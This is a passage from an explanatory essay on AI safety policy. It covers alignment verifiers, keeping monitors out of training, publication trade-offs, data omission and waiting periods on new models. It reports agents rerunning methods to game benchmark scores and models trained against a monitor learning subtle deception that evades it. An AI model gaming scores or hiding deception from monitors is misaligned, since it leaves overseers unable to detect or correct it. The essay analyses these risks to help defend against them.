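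The study also shows how a small test can miss harm. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. Their instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed, even though they all scored lower on that test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten.

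A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests. Other failures may be too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some may appear only after days of work, which would leave agents with far fewer attempts.

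Agents could use the same procedure to raise capability scores. It became safety research because people chose alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier project on scalable oversight, asks how alignment can keep up when models help develop their successors. AI agents can progress fastest where they have a score to improve, and capabilities research already has many such scores. A good alignment benchmark could therefore direct a lot of cheap AI labour towards safety. This is a strong argument for building verifiers for alignment research, as long as people keep checking what the scores leave out.

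### Keeping a verifier out of training

A verifier can lose much of its value for oversight once a developer trains on it. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in every 1,000 and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model to avoid being caught, and the model stops giving 60 of those 90 answers but makes the other 30 subtle enough to escape the monitor. It now gives 40 deceptive answers, including the 10 that the monitor missed before, and the monitor catches none of them.

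The model has improved, but the developer can no longer detect the remaining problem. A second monitor that wasn't used in training could still catch many of the 40 answers, because training hasn't taught the model to evade it. This works only if the two monitors miss different things, since an answer that gets past one will often get past the other if both check for the same signs.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to use AI for both training and monitoring. Shah and colleagues argue that people alone can't oversee systems far more capable than themselves, especially at the speed and scale of machines. Their first line of defence uses AI to help people judge a model's work, then trains the model on those judgments. The second assumes that training may have failed, so it treats the model as an insider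 who might be disloyal, limits what it can access and monitors what it does.

Shah and colleagues note that developers may want to keep these monitors out of training so that the model doesn't learn to hide bad behaviour. Their paper describes a plan, so it isn't evidence of how well this division works. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly. A sudden jump would leave no chance to test the methods on slightly weaker systems first.

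Keeping a good verifier out of training can mean giving up a large improvement in performance. A team that had reserved the Qwen team's shortcut monitor for evaluation would have missed a gain of about 20 points in honest passes, while a competitor might have trained with the monitor and got that gain.

The same task can be useful for both training and testing. Redwood Research proposes forecasting both as practice in making judgments and as a test of whether a model that has never trained on forecasting can work out how to do it well. A developer who trains a model on forecasting can no longer use it for that test. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training on some types of task, testing on others and then swapping them. They consider using all the tasks, including the old tests, in the final training run, but call this somewhat risky. They would not do it if small changes in training often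 cause problems, because they could no longer test the result.

Even a test used only to block releases can become less reliable with repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If a developer submits ten versions of the model, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, assuming the errors are independent. The developer would then have used the test to select a dangerous model it fails to catch, without ever training on it. A rule for such tests would therefore have to limit attempts as well as forbid training.

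Inside a single project, computer security can enforce the separation. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents from the hidden benchmarks, and a separate program returned only scores. Once a grader is public, though, any developer can use it as a reward, and outsiders would have trouble proving from the finished model that the developer had done so.

An independent organisation could keep the grader and tell developers only whether a model passed. People inside the laboratories could also inspect training records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal requirement for evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check whether a company trained on a reserved verifier, but would find it harder to tell whether the company had built a close copy.

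### What to publish

Keeping a verifier secret limits how much it can speed up other developers, but it also prevents them from using it for safety. Amodei favours spreading safety methods. He argues that companies can adopt one another's published methods and that competition for staff and customers encourages them to match good practices. He admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

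The critic of Greenblatt and Stastny is more cautious and thinks even vague details may be enough for others to reproduce a technique. The critic recommends that people working on dual-use methods ask outsiders to look for ways the work could backfire, publicly if the idea itself is safe to share. The critic also recommends that they decide how to handle dangerous findings before they have an exciting result they want to publish.

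Keeping a method secret may not delay other teams much if they are close behind. OpenAI kept its method for grading olympiad proofs mostly secret, but DeepSeek published one of its own within months. The delay could be much longer in a subject that no laboratory is working on.

Researchers can also publish only part of a project. For example, they might describe the kinds of mistakes a grader makes and give the grader to independent evaluators, but withhold the training data. This would reduce the capability benefit without removing it, because developers would still learn which mistakes to fix in their own graders.

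Researchers could also use unpublished work to test models. Redwood Research notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, have unpublished conceptual research. Models could not have learned its conclusions from public text, so researchers could test whether a model reaches similar ones by itself. Publishing the work would spoil the test for later models.

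### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers can also decline to train on a dangerous subject. Reinforcement learning suits cyberattacks because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks.

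Leaving out the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the omission reduced the improvement between the two models by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

Much of the rest probably came from general skill at programming and using a computer. A model that can find and repair a bug already has some of the skills needed to exploit one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning than before, across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

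This is one test from one company, so other omissions could have larger or smaller effects. Omitting a subject that has less in common with the rest of the training might reduce the model's skill in that subject more. Anyone with the model's weights can also train it on hacking, which could undo the omission. Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that researchers have not found a reliable way to do it and that removal may also damage useful skills.

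The result suggests that safety researchers who refuse to build a verifier for one skill may delay that skill only slightly if models are training on closely related tasks.

### Slowing the use of new models

The remaining option is to slow the growth of capabilities directly, which doesn't depend on keeping verifiers away from developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies must do this so that efforts to prevent risks can keep up. At the end of November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait.

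As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research aimed at improving capabilities. It can use the model for safety research immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

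| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports the idea but thinks the wait should be longer, and would prefer to pause AI research and seek an international agreement.

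Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical. Häggström calculates that if AI goes through six more generations before Anthropic loses control of it, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He argues that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

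Even a modest wait could strengthen the case for building verifiers. On the earlier illustrative figures, a verifier that raises the pace of progress by 10% and arrives six months early leaves safety researchers with about 18 fewer days. A two-month wait would more than make up for the time lost to three such verifiers. But this supports building verifiers only if they make the wait more likely or more useful. Otherwise, safety researchers still lose about 18 days to each one.

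A new model could do safety research while the rules keep it away from capabilities research, and verifiers could make this wait much more useful. Claude Sonnet 5's alignment experiment took about 60 hours, so a laboratory could run five such experiments in sequence in 14 days, or 30 in 75 days. Without good alignment benchmarks, the model would have fewer problems to work on and people would find it harder to judge its results.

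Amodei's proposal would also let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputes because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He prefers limits on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Better verifiers would give regulators stronger evidence for a decision to block a model. Laboratories have less commercial reason to build verifiers for this purpose than to build graders for code.

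However, the exemption for safety research could let a laboratory stockpile improvements during the wait. For example, a new model might build graders that find flaws in AI experiments, for use in oversight. When the wait ends, the laboratory could use them to train its next model. Häggström's figure of 84 days rests on the assumption that no such stockpile builds up. To prevent one, the rules would have to bar the laboratory from using graders built during the wait in capabilities training for some time afterwards, and evaluators inside the laboratory would have to check compliance.
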